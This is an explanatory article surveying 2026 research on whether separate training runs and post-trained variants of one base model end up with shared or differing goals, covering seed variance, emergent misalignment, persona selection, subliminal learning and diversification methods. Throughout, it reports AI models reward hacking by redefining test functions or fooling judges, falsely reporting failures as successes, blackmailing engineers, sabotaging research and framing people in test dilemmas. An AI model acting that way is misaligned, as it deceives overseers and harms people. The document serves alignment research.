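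Three runs each of a Gemma and a Phi model did not show the same large spread, though a spread that large could easily fail to appear in only three runs. Eight runs with a different training algorithm ranged only from 67 to 81 percent, but those models also solved fewer puzzles.

Some of the spread may come from runs changing in the same direction at different speeds. When the researchers continued three of the 1.5-billion-weight runs to step 600, all three ended with admission rates of 4 percent or less, but five 7-billion-weight runs still ranged from 0 to 92 percent at that step. These samples are too small to show whether the runs would eventually reach similar rates.

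### Rounding and luck

Two runs with different seeds differ in many ways at once, so Feng and colleagues also changed one thing at a time. They first varied how the batches were split, which changes only the rounding. Across six ways of splitting, admission rates ranged from 19 to 85 percent and solve rates from 33 to 46 percent. Two splits that started from the same weights produced updates that differed by about 2 percent. Repeating a run with the same split gave an identical model all five times, so rounding must have caused the divergence.

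Moving a run to another type of chip also changed its rounding, and its admission rate was 20 percent instead of 79. A developer who records the seed but not the hardware therefore can't be sure of reproducing the model.

In the second test, the researchers saved the complete state of a run at step 150, including the weights, the optimiser's memory and the position in the data. They then continued the run from that state ten times, changing only the random draws used to pick the model's words. The ten continuations ended with admission rates between 11 and 88 percent, the widest range in eight such tests. The typical standard deviation across the eight tests was 10 percentage points, about half that of the 20 full runs.

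Ten continuations from one run's state at step 240, with only 60 steps left, ended between 61 and 87 percent. Ten from another run's state at the same step ended between 18 and 53 percent. The two ranges don't overlap, so a run's history clearly matters, but chance in the last 60 steps can still change the result considerably. The outcome is therefore path dependent, but it isn't fixed early in the run.

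### Why small differences grow

Supervised fine-tuning corrects drift. If half of the examples contain a certain phrase and the model has come to use it 70 percent of the time, training on those examples pulls the rate back towards half. Reinforcement learning has no fixed examples to correct drift in this way. The model learns from answers it has just written, and if the reward doesn't depend on the phrase, it doesn't pull the phrase's frequency in either direction.

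Chance can still change how often the model uses the phrase. Suppose the phrase appears in half of the model's answers, and three out of eight answers are correct. One time in eight, all three correct answers will contain the phrase by chance, and the update will tend to make it more common along with the arithmetic that earned the reward. Later batches may or may not cancel this effect. A rounding difference between two runs can start the same process by changing one word in one answer, after which the runs learn from different text.

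This wandering is fastest when the model uses the phrase about half the time. The variance of a yes-or-no choice is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. The wandering stops if the phrase disappears, because training can't reinforce something the model never writes. Feng and colleagues saw this in a programming task, where even a direct reward for honest failure reports did not bring them back once the model had stopped producing them.

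*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tested whether a process this simple can predict real training. The researchers trained small Qwen models on programming problems with a loophole that let the model earn full reward by defining the function that tested its own code. Their simulator contains no neural network. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a cheating answer and any other answer, draws answers from them, and updates the probabilities based on those draws.

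The simulator, fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, predicted when a model with 4 billion would cheat on half of its answers. Across eight recipes, its prediction of the median step at which this happened was off by 11 percent on average. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict the median of five others gave an average error of 24 percent. The timing of cheating therefore varies a lot between seeds, and repeated sampling and reinforcement seem to account for much of its overall pattern.

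Feng and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. Admissions occur only in failed answers. When some of the eight answers to a puzzle succeed, training makes the whole text of the failed ones less likely, including any admission of failure. This happened in all 517 groups of answers where it could have. But when they removed the effect, the spread across runs did not detectably shrink, and the solve rate fell by about 6 percentage points.

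### A phrase with and without a rule

The frequency of a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question", also varied widely between runs, which suggests that the instability in admitting failure isn't specific to honesty. The researchers had put the phrase in an arbitrary half of the fine-tuning examples with solved puzzles and an arbitrary half of those with failures. The fine-tuned model used it in 49 percent of its answers, but after reinforcement learning the figure ranged from 0 to 90 percent, depending on the run.

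In the version with a rule, every prompt ended with "Marker: A" or "Marker: B", and the examples contained the phrase after A and never after B. All 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at step 150. At step 300, 19 still did, and the other followed it more than 99 percent of the time.

This supports the principle that runs differ most in what training leaves unconstrained. The constraint need not come from the reward, which did not depend on the phrase in either version. Fine-tuning had made it nearly certain when the model would use the phrase, so chance could do little to make the runs differ.

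The principle doesn't explain why two nonsense sentences had quite different spreads when the fine-tuning examples attached both to failures in the same way. The frequency of "Roses are red, violets are blue" ranged from 10 to 91 percent, while the frequency of a sentence about a copper kettle ranged from 59 to 94 percent.

Where a reward does favour one behaviour over another, separate runs can find the same thing. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with another AI model as the judge. Some judges accept nonsense as a correct answer, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues predicted which trick a run would exploit first from

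rewards per step = answers per step × share of answers that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

The researchers planted two competing tricks in the fine-tuning data, in three combinations, and ran each combination with two seeds. In all six runs, the model first exploited the trick with the higher expected number of rewards per step. For example, with 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2 percent of them and fools the judge 69 percent of the time earns about 3.5 rewards per step on average.

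The same runs also show that chance can still affect which trick a model ends up using. In one combination, both models began by relying on the same trick, though another, initially rarer one fooled the judge more often. With one seed, the rarer trick later overtook the common one and replaced it. With the other seed, the rarer trick had already vanished from the model's answers, so the common one stayed.

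Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks because the original model almost never produced them. *Countdown-Code* (2026) similarly reports that a few cheating demonstrations before reinforcement learning were enough to make models cheat when they otherwise would not have. A developer who changes those few examples may change the outcome for every seed.

### A penalty that makes runs agree

Feng and colleagues reduced the spread by penalising a model for moving away from its starting point, much as in the experiments with reward models. They applied the penalty only to failed answers in the right format. The standard deviation of admission rates over 20 runs fell from 0.189 to 0.089, but the average solve rate also fell, by 6 percentage points.

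Slower learning accounts for about half of this reduction in standard deviation. Without the penalty, the models had reached the same solve rate by step 150, when the standard deviation was 0.139.

On the shortest-path task, the penalty cut the spread by 70 percent but lowered the solve rate by 8 points. In 19 pairs of runs of a model with 7 billion weights, it cut the spread to about a third, and the solve rate rose by 7 points. The larger model also became more candid about failure, with false claims of success falling from 27 to 14 percent of failures and silent wrong answers from 21 to 2 percent. Feng and colleagues tested only one larger model on one task, so they don't conclude that the penalty has no downside for larger models.

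When the researchers applied the penalty only to the failed reasoning before the place where a report would begin, it worked about as well as the full version and limited improvement at the task about as much. When they applied it only to the 16 tokens around that place, they could detect no benefit, so the penalty did not work by protecting the admission itself. The text that must be kept stable seems to be largely the same text that the model must change to get better at the task.

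The penalty preserves the starting model's behaviour. That behaviour was mostly honest here, but the penalty would also preserve a bad habit in every run. A developer who wants independent models would have to remove or weaken such a penalty and accept less predictable behaviour.

### Goal, habit or format

A model that doesn't admit failure could be pursuing an aim, such as looking successful, or it could have lost the habit of adding a closing remark. To find out where the runs diverged, Feng and colleagues cut off failed answers right after the last attempt and let the models continue from there.

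In the main recipe, models admitted 71 percent of these failures without intervention and 76 percent when they restarted from the cut with nothing added. When the researchers inserted a blank line, which is how failure reports began in the fine-tuning examples, the rate rose to 83 percent. The standard deviation between runs fell to 0.069, from 0.156 without intervention. Adding a message that a checker had found the answer wrong did not make the runs more consistent. Supplying the first two words of a report raised admissions by about 14 more points.

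The result fits a habit tied to a format much better than an aim to conceal failures, since a model with that aim would have little reason to confess because of a blank line. Two runs of 7-billion-parameter models that seldom admitted failure did so 97 and 100 percent of the time once the researchers supplied enough of the opening words. These results don't show whether a model that didn't admit failure had noticed its mistake.

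The variation in admissions is also evidence against a settled aim. If some runs had a policy of admitting failures and others of concealing them, their admission rates would be near 100 and 0 percent, and you could predict from the run whether the model would admit a given failure. But differences between runs account for only about 15 percent of the variance in whether a model admits a particular failure in the 20 main runs, and about 36 percent in the 7-billion-weight runs. Most of these models tend towards admitting failures or leaving them out, but the same model will often admit one failure and not mention the next.

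The 20 runs therefore don't meet the test for different goals, which requires consistent choices. The differences between runs still matter to anyone who relies on the models' reports. Across the 7-billion-weight runs, the share of failures falsely reported as successes ranged from 2 to 59 percent, although some of those reports may be honest mistakes, like the sum that left out the 19.

### Cheating and dangerous advice across seeds

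Other studies from 2026 followed behaviour that looks more like pursuing a bad aim. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 120 billion weights that was rewarded for giving dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice. In some runs it was also rewarded for obeying formatting instructions.

Dangerous advice began to rise sharply at different points in different 2,000-step runs of one recipe, several hundred steps apart, and in some runs it never did. Obedience to the formatting instructions rose steadily in every run. Both behaviours earned reward, so rewarding a behaviour isn't enough to make runs develop it alike. The model also has to produce the behaviour often enough for training to reinforce it, and dangerous advice rose sooner when a prompt described the model as a dangerous assistant.

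The average over such seeds can fail to describe any one of them, as with the agents in CoinRun. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their averaged curves combine runs at different stages of the same transition.

The researchers mainly aimed to confine the bad behaviour to prompts with a special marker, by first training the model on documents that explained the marker. Only one of the document collections about unsafe behaviour kept every reinforcement learning seed close to harmless when the marker was absent. When the researchers repeated the document stage with a fresh sample of the same size and kind, the protection was much weaker. The earlier agreement between reinforcement learning seeds therefore did not show how much the document stage could vary.

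Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave a Llama model with 70 billion weights programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that it could earn reward by cheating. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more in other settings, while runs where it never learned to cheat showed no such rise. One test gave the model a chance to frame a colleague for misconduct so that its firm would expand the AI's role.

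Among the runs that learned to cheat, the recipe affected the misalignment score more than the seed did. Five runs of the basic recipe scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Four runs of a second recipe, in which the model first read documents presenting cheating of this kind as acceptable, scored between 0.37 and 0.55. The second recipe also led to cheating more reliably. Each score averages ten measures, so two runs with the same score could still misbehave in different ways.

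## Different post-training on one shared base model

A developer who wants models with different goals can vary the recipe as well as the seed. Jose and Stastny found that changing the recipe shifted a model's misbehaviour more than changing the seed did. Post-training is the cheapest stage to repeat, so the developer could pretrain one base model, copy it, and train each copy with its own data, written principles or objective. Cleo Nardo, who writes about AI safety, proposed this strategy in 2026 and suggested comparing models by their *kinship*, the fraction of training steps they share before they diverge.

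If pretraining takes 1,000,000 steps and each variant then gets 10,000 steps of its own, two variants share 1,000,000 of 1,010,000 steps, so their kinship is 0.99. This measure is easy to calculate, but it doesn't account for what the steps do. A few thousand fine-tuning examples barely lower kinship but can greatly change a model's behavior. Two CoinRun agents from different seeds share no steps, so their kinship is 0, yet such agents still generally ran past the coin.

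### Large changes from a narrow lesson

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. How often it appears depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

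Fine-tuning on wrong answers in fields other than coding can also cause broad misalignment, as insecure code does. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers with three random seeds. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, but the correct answers did not. When a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, the model first suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

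Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In separate runs, Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for insecure code and for wrong answers about health, law and car maintenance, and again found significant misalignment in many cases. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, so they infer that broad misalignment is easy for such a model to reach, perhaps because the base model already represents something like it.

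The effect was weaker when the training data was more natural. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, though they deceived more and sabotaged oversight more often. Training on wrong answers written by people made a model broadly misaligned only if it had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with.

Even the strongest of these results do not meet the test for different goals, which requires consistent choices. A model that gives a misaligned answer one time in five still usually gives an ordinary one, and most of the questions ask for opinions or advice, so the answers reveal little about what the model would do. Emergent misalignment shows that a small dataset can change a model's behavior on nearly every topic, but not that the model has a new goal.

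A developer may be able to make two quite different variants from the same examples. Betley and colleagues found that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when they presented the insecure code as material for a security course. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a general method. They put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and left it out during testing. The model still learned to write insecure code, but it became much less misaligned elsewhere. The same sentence also worked on examples of cheating and on examples of an assistant claiming odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. A similar sentence that didn't mention any bad behaviour had no such effect.

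Tan and colleagues think the sentence works by making the examples less surprising, since a model that has just read that it is evil can predict an evil act without changing its general character. But framing does not always reduce misalignment. In Nadaf's experiments on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time after training on the educational version.

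### Different data, the same bad character

Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad examples can become misaligned in the same way. Wang and colleagues studied misaligned versions of GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into many features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. Of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. One, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined, whether the bad examples concerned health, law or cars. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them.

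The features were so consistent that the researchers could tell the misaligned models from the others by how much one feature's activity had risen on a single prompt. About 200 harmless examples were enough to bring a model trained on insecure code back to normal.

Nadaf found a comparable structure in the Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same reply after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and again after one that described the speaker as cautious, so any difference in internal activity had to come from how the prompt described the speaker. For each of four unrelated fields, Nadaf summarised this difference as four directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional activity. The directions from different fields overlapped by 51 percent on average, compared with less than 0.1 percent expected by chance.

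Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad examples while removing these directions from its activity at every step. Across three seeds, the rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing random directions instead made no difference. Adding the identified directions to the model without fine-tuning it produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. Removing them during training is not a practical cure, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing them out of the weights after training, and all three failed.

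Models trained separately on different kinds of bad advice shared an internal direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with about 0.11 by chance. This is the most relevant result for a developer who plans to vary the training data, because errors in one variant's medical data and another's financial data could give both variants much the same bad character. All of Nadaf's measurements come from one model and started from a version already trained to follow instructions, so they cannot show whether the structure dates from pretraining.

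### Post-training as a choice among characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation for these results in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that post-training mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a base model can portray, and that the Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. In its simplest form, the update follows Bayes' rule:

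P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

The table applies this to made-up numbers for an assistant that inserts security flaws into code without being asked.

| Character | Probability before training | Chance that it would write such code | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 94% | 2% | 44% | 3% |
| Careless | 5% | 30% | 35% | 35% |
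| Malicious | 1% | 90% | 21% | 62% |

Two examples raise the probability of the malicious character from 1 percent to 62 percent. If the user had asked for insecure code to teach a class, all three characters would have written it, and the probabilities would not have changed. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain both emergent misalignment and why changing the prompt works. They think the strict Bayesian version is somewhat too strong, because post-training can probably also teach new abilities.

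Evidence from inside the networks supports the general picture. The "toxic persona" feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another group found an axis in several models' activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, and the same axis already existed in the corresponding base models. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may find features from pretraining easier to recognise than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

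On the persona view, a developer should be able to make very different variants of one base model, because the model can portray an enormous range of characters. But the Bayesian formula implies that training changes only the traits that the examples give evidence about. Suppose a base model assigns a 30 percent probability to an AI character resisting shutdown, and a developer trains one variant on blunt replies and another on warm ones. If blunt and warm characters are equally likely to resist, both variants will still resist 30 percent of the time, however different they sound.

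Variants may also draw on the same few stock characters from fiction. One of the first things an assistant learns is that it is an AI, and the fiction in its training data contains many bad AIs. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and started its reasoning for it with a phrase about hiding a secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. If the text came from pretraining, another variant of the same base model could easily produce the same goal.

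### Training a character on purpose

Anthropic trains its Claude models towards a single character, which it describes in a document called Claude's constitution. No leading developer appears to have announced a policy of giving one base model several characters so that the resulting models have different goals. But Anthropic's experiments show what such training could change.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested models in fictional dilemmas where an AI agent could blackmail an engineer, sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime. These tests come closer to measuring goals than opinion questions do, because the model has to choose an action. The researchers mostly compared training datasets rather than seeds. Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22 percent of the time across the three dilemmas.

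| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own, with carefully rewritten replies | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

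In the first two sets of dilemmas, the AI always turned down the chance to misbehave, and the difference in results came from the reasons given in the text. A developer who wants to vary the character of several models might therefore get more from changing the explanations in the training data than from changing the actions. The advice data achieved the same effect with 3 million tokens as the dilemmas did with 85 million, even though they never put the AI itself in a difficult position.

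Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. With a large collection of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary conversations with difficult users. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, and the model kept improving during that training.

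Other results from the same work show how narrowly a trained character can apply. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. In one of the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

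The researchers think a model falls back on its pretraining wherever safety training has left a gap. Claude Sonnet 4 had learned good conduct almost entirely from conversations. When it received tools and a dramatic situation, it continued the story the way an AI would in its pretraining text. Variants with different conversational training might all do the same, because they would share both the base model and the gap.

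Documents and stories may be a better way to make variants differ in such situations, because they change what the model expects of AIs in general. Each variant could have its own small collection, since 30 million tokens of stories is a ten-thousandth of the text used for one Pythia model. But the outcome could be hard to control. O'Brien and colleagues found that repeating a document stage with a fresh sample of the same kind gave much weaker protection.

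### What variants still share

Some traits survive a change of post-training data. Itzhak and colleagues found that the cognitive biases of their fine-tuned models clustered by base model. They conclude that fine-tuning affects how a model expresses its biases more than which biases it has. The same pattern appeared in the values that reward models inherit from Llama or Gemma. The refusal patterns of the 150 safety-trained models also differed far more between pretraining seeds than between post-training seeds.

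Anthropic's experience with its current models supports the same conclusion. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anyone who compares variants by reading their replies and written reasoning could therefore miss something the variants share.

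A variant can also keep a character it does not normally show. Tan and colleagues trained one Qwen model to reply in capitals when a prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when a prompt called it Bob, so one set of weights can hold several trained characters. Their models that had learned to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned could still give misaligned answers when told in a prompt that they wrote insecure code. Two variants could behave quite differently by default but share a hidden character that the same unusual prompt would bring out in both.

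How much this matters depends partly on whether the network has goals beyond those of the characters it plays. Marks and colleagues describe two extremes. At one, the network is like a neutral simulator with no aims, and variants with different characters would have different goals in every sense that matters. At the other, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. If those aims came from the base model, every variant would have them, and comparing characters would not reveal them. Marks and colleagues are unsure where real models lie between these extremes.

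Some researchers think reusing characters from pretraining is the easiest way for a network to fit its post-training data, which counts against the network having aims separate from those characters' aims. Post-trained models also behave much like base models outside conversations. For example, when researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file.

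In one experiment, a preference of Claude Sonnet 4.5 affected its predictions of text outside the Assistant's own replies. The model had to complete a user's sentence with the result of a coin toss, which would decide whether the model solved a dice problem or wrote a program for poisoning a city's water. It gave an 88 percent probability to the result that led to the dice problem and 1 percent to the other. In tests of this kind, the base model typically gave each outcome about 50 percent. The preference must therefore have come from post-training rather than from the base model, so models post-trained differently from the same base could differ in it.

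Marks and colleagues acknowledge that long reinforcement learning might eventually create aims that do not belong to any character. Variants trained separately in this way would not automatically share such aims. But if they all trained on the same tasks with the same rewards, they might acquire similar ones, much as separate CoinRun agents did.

Even a small chance of a shared flaw matters, by the same arithmetic as for five runs of an uncertain recipe. Suppose each of five variants has a 50 percent chance of having a particular flaw. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance that the base model determines whether all the variants have it or none do, and that otherwise each variant has it independently. The overall chance that all five have it is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 12 percent, and making more variants cannot reduce this below 10 percent.

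### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Variants of one base model can also grow more alike if they learn from one another's outputs. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called *subliminal learning*. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, traits pass this way only between models that start from the same weights.

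The reason becomes clear from the gradient. Suppose a teacher and a student are variants of one base model, so their weights differ only by a small amount δ. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the outputs for some text. The teacher's outputs on that text then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

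step = ε · JᵀJδ

where ε is the step size. To see whether this brings the student closer to the teacher, multiply the step by δ:

δ · step = ε · ‖Jδ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If their outputs on the text differ, the step moves the student's weights closer to the teacher's, including weights that affect other topics. The argument fails for models from separate pretraining runs because their weights are too far apart for Jδ to approximate the difference between their outputs.

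A model with two weights, u and v, can illustrate this. Its output on number sequences is u + v, its liking for cats is u, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like cats raises u to 1, which also raises its output on numbers to 1. A student with the same start trains only on the numbers. Gradient descent raises u and v equally until they add up to 1, so the student's liking for cats rises to 0.5. In a student from another seed, the rest of the network might connect these weights differently, so that the output on numbers is v − u. Training that student to match the teacher raises v to 0.5 and lowers u to −0.5, so it likes cats less than before.

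The argument guarantees the direction of a small step but not the size of the effect, which can be negligible. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the effect depended heavily on the training settings. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Its *rank* limits how complex the addition can be. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights named wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, it named them in 1 percent at rank 2, 50 percent at rank 32 and 10 percent at rank 512. Full fine-tuning transferred no preference, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank.

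The prompt mattered just as much. A student trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction and tested without one named wolves at most 13 percent of the time at any rank. When both training and testing used an instruction that called the model ChatGPT, the figure reached 98 percent. Nief and colleagues also found that the particular random numbers a teacher produced affected the result much more than the student's training seed did.

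These teachers had the same weights as their students and got their preferences from a prompt. Real variants would get their preferences from training, which is the case the gradient argument describes, so these results do not show how easily traits would pass between variants. The safest assumption is that traits might pass between them.

Developers have a reason to train models on each other's output, which is cheap to produce. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the dilemmas and the replies for the advice dataset of Kutasov and colleagues. If one variant wrote the training data for four others, each with a different set of principles, all four might pick up traits of that variant that appear in none of the principles. Reading the data would not reveal this, since the numbers in the cat experiment contained no reference to cats.

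Tan and colleagues found early signs that naming the trait in a prompt during training can reduce the transfer, but the developer would have to know which trait to name. Using a teacher with a different base model from the student's should block the hidden transfer, though the student can still learn whatever the teacher's text openly expresses.

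## Training models to differ on purpose

A developer can train for difference directly by penalising a second model for answering like the first. Giving each model different post-training data is less direct, and may not change the trait that matters. Researchers developed the main methods for direct training between 2020 and 2023, using classifiers that are tiny by current standards, and have since applied related ideas to reward models.

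### Agreement on labelled data, disagreement elsewhere

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train two models in sequence:

1. Train the first model in the ordinary way on labelled data.
2. Collect unlabelled inputs that differ from the training data. Nobody has to know the right answers.
3. Train the second model on the same labelled data, with an extra term in its loss that grows when it agrees with the first model on the unlabelled inputs.

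For a yes-or-no question, the second model's loss is

loss = L(labelled data) + α · average of A(x) over the unlabelled inputs

A(x) = −ln[ p₁ · (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁) · p₂ ]

L is the ordinary classification loss, and α sets the weight of the extra term. p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to "yes" for the input x. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the models would answer differently if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

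Suppose again that every labelled object is either both round and red, and labelled "yes", or neither, and labelled "no". The first model has learned to classify objects by shape, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for round objects and 0.1 for others. The unlabelled inputs are round blue objects and square red ones.

| Rule the second model learns | "Yes" for a round blue object | "Yes" for a square red object | A(x) for either object |
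|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, like the first model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.71 |
| Shape and colour equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Colour | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.20 |

Shape and colour fit the labelled data equally well, so L does not favour either, and the extra term pushes the second model towards colour. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of this case the second model ignores the first model's feature completely. The proof requires unlabelled inputs for which the two features predict different labels.

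Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train both models at once, as two output layers, or heads, on one shared network. Their example is a classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, so it could go by the animal or by the background. They do not ask for as much disagreement as possible, because a head that always gives the opposite of the other head's answer disagrees completely while using the same feature. Instead, they minimise the *mutual information* between the two heads' answers on unlabelled pictures:

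I = sum over all pairs of answers (a, b) of p(a, b) · ln[ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

The mutual information I is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Suppose the unlabelled pictures are split equally among cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. A head that classifies by animal and one that classifies by background then agree on half the pictures, and I = 0. If the two heads always agreed or always disagreed, I would be ln 2, or about 0.69. A head that called every picture a cow would also make I zero, so another term keeps each head's proportions of cow and camel answers close to the expected ones.

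Lee and colleagues tested this on bird photographs. In the training set, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8 percent. Choosing the better of two ordinary networks with the help of a few labels gave 36.0 percent, while choosing the better of two heads trained to differ gave 82.4 percent. Changing the objective therefore produced much more useful variety than changing the seed, which produced almost none.

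The method needs pictures that separate the two rules, and a developer who has such pictures could also label some and train on them. Moving the coin in 2 percent of CoinRun levels similarly added training examples that separated two rules. Training for disagreement needs fewer labels. On the bird photographs, it did better with 4 labels than two ways of training on labelled examples did with 128.

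### Differences near the training data

An earlier method needs no unlabelled inputs. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, look at how each model's score changes when the input changes slightly. The gradient of the score with respect to the input gives the direction in which the score rises fastest. For models f and g, the loss is

loss = L(f) + L(g) + λ · average of cos²(angle between the two gradients)

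The last term is 1 when both models respond to the same change in the input and 0 when their gradients are at right angles.

The two-weight network from ordinary training scores objects as 0.8 · round + 0.2 · red, so its gradient is (0.8, 0.2). A second ordinary run has the same gradient, so the penalty is 1. A model that uses only colour has the gradient (0, 1), which reduces the penalty to 0.06. To reduce it to zero and still fit the training data, a model would have to score objects as −0.33 · round + 1.33 · red, which counts roundness against an object even though nothing in the data supports that.

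On artificial two-dimensional data with gaps, Ross and colleagues found that random restarts gave essentially identical models, while their penalty gave models that divided the empty regions differently. On five real datasets, they trained on the half of the data closest to the centre and tested on the rest. The errors of restarted networks correlated at 0.9 to 1.0, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for networks trained with the penalty. The penalty clearly improved accuracy on two of the datasets and hardly changed it on the other three.

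They compared this with an older penalty that encourages different predictions on the training data itself. The penalty had no effect at low settings, and at a high setting it reduced one of the two models to random guessing.

### Inputs the developer did not supply

All these methods control behaviour only on or near inputs that the developer has. Pagliardini and colleagues measured how much the results depend on the choice of inputs. The unlabelled inputs came from the same source as the test inputs in the first setting below, and from a different source in the second.

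| Task | Ordinary training | Unlabelled inputs from the test source | Unlabelled inputs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes, each shown with a matching digit | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Vehicles, each shown with a matching digit | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours in tissue from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

The figures for disagreement training are for the better of the two models. In the vehicle task, a car always appeared with a 0 and a truck with a 1 during training, but this pairing did not hold in the test. Most of the benefit disappeared when the unlabelled pictures showed frogs, cats and other things instead of vehicles. On photographs of household objects, the method made little difference with either kind of unlabelled input.

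Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied the share of unlabelled pictures in which digit and vehicle still matched. The method of Pagliardini and colleagues worked best when none matched, and the mutual-information method worked best when half did. A method's accuracy could drop by up to 30 percentage points on other mixtures. As the share approached 100 percent, both methods fell to chance, because the two rules gave the same answer on every picture, so no penalty could separate them.

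That last case is the worrying one for AI goals, because two models can disagree on every input the developer supplied and still share an aim that affects their behaviour only in situations nobody thought to include. Pagliardini and colleagues describe another failure, in which the second model can learn to tell the unlabelled inputs from the training data when that is easier than learning a new feature. It would then answer differently only on inputs that look like the unlabelled set. A language model might do the same if it could recognise the prompts its developer used to enforce disagreement.

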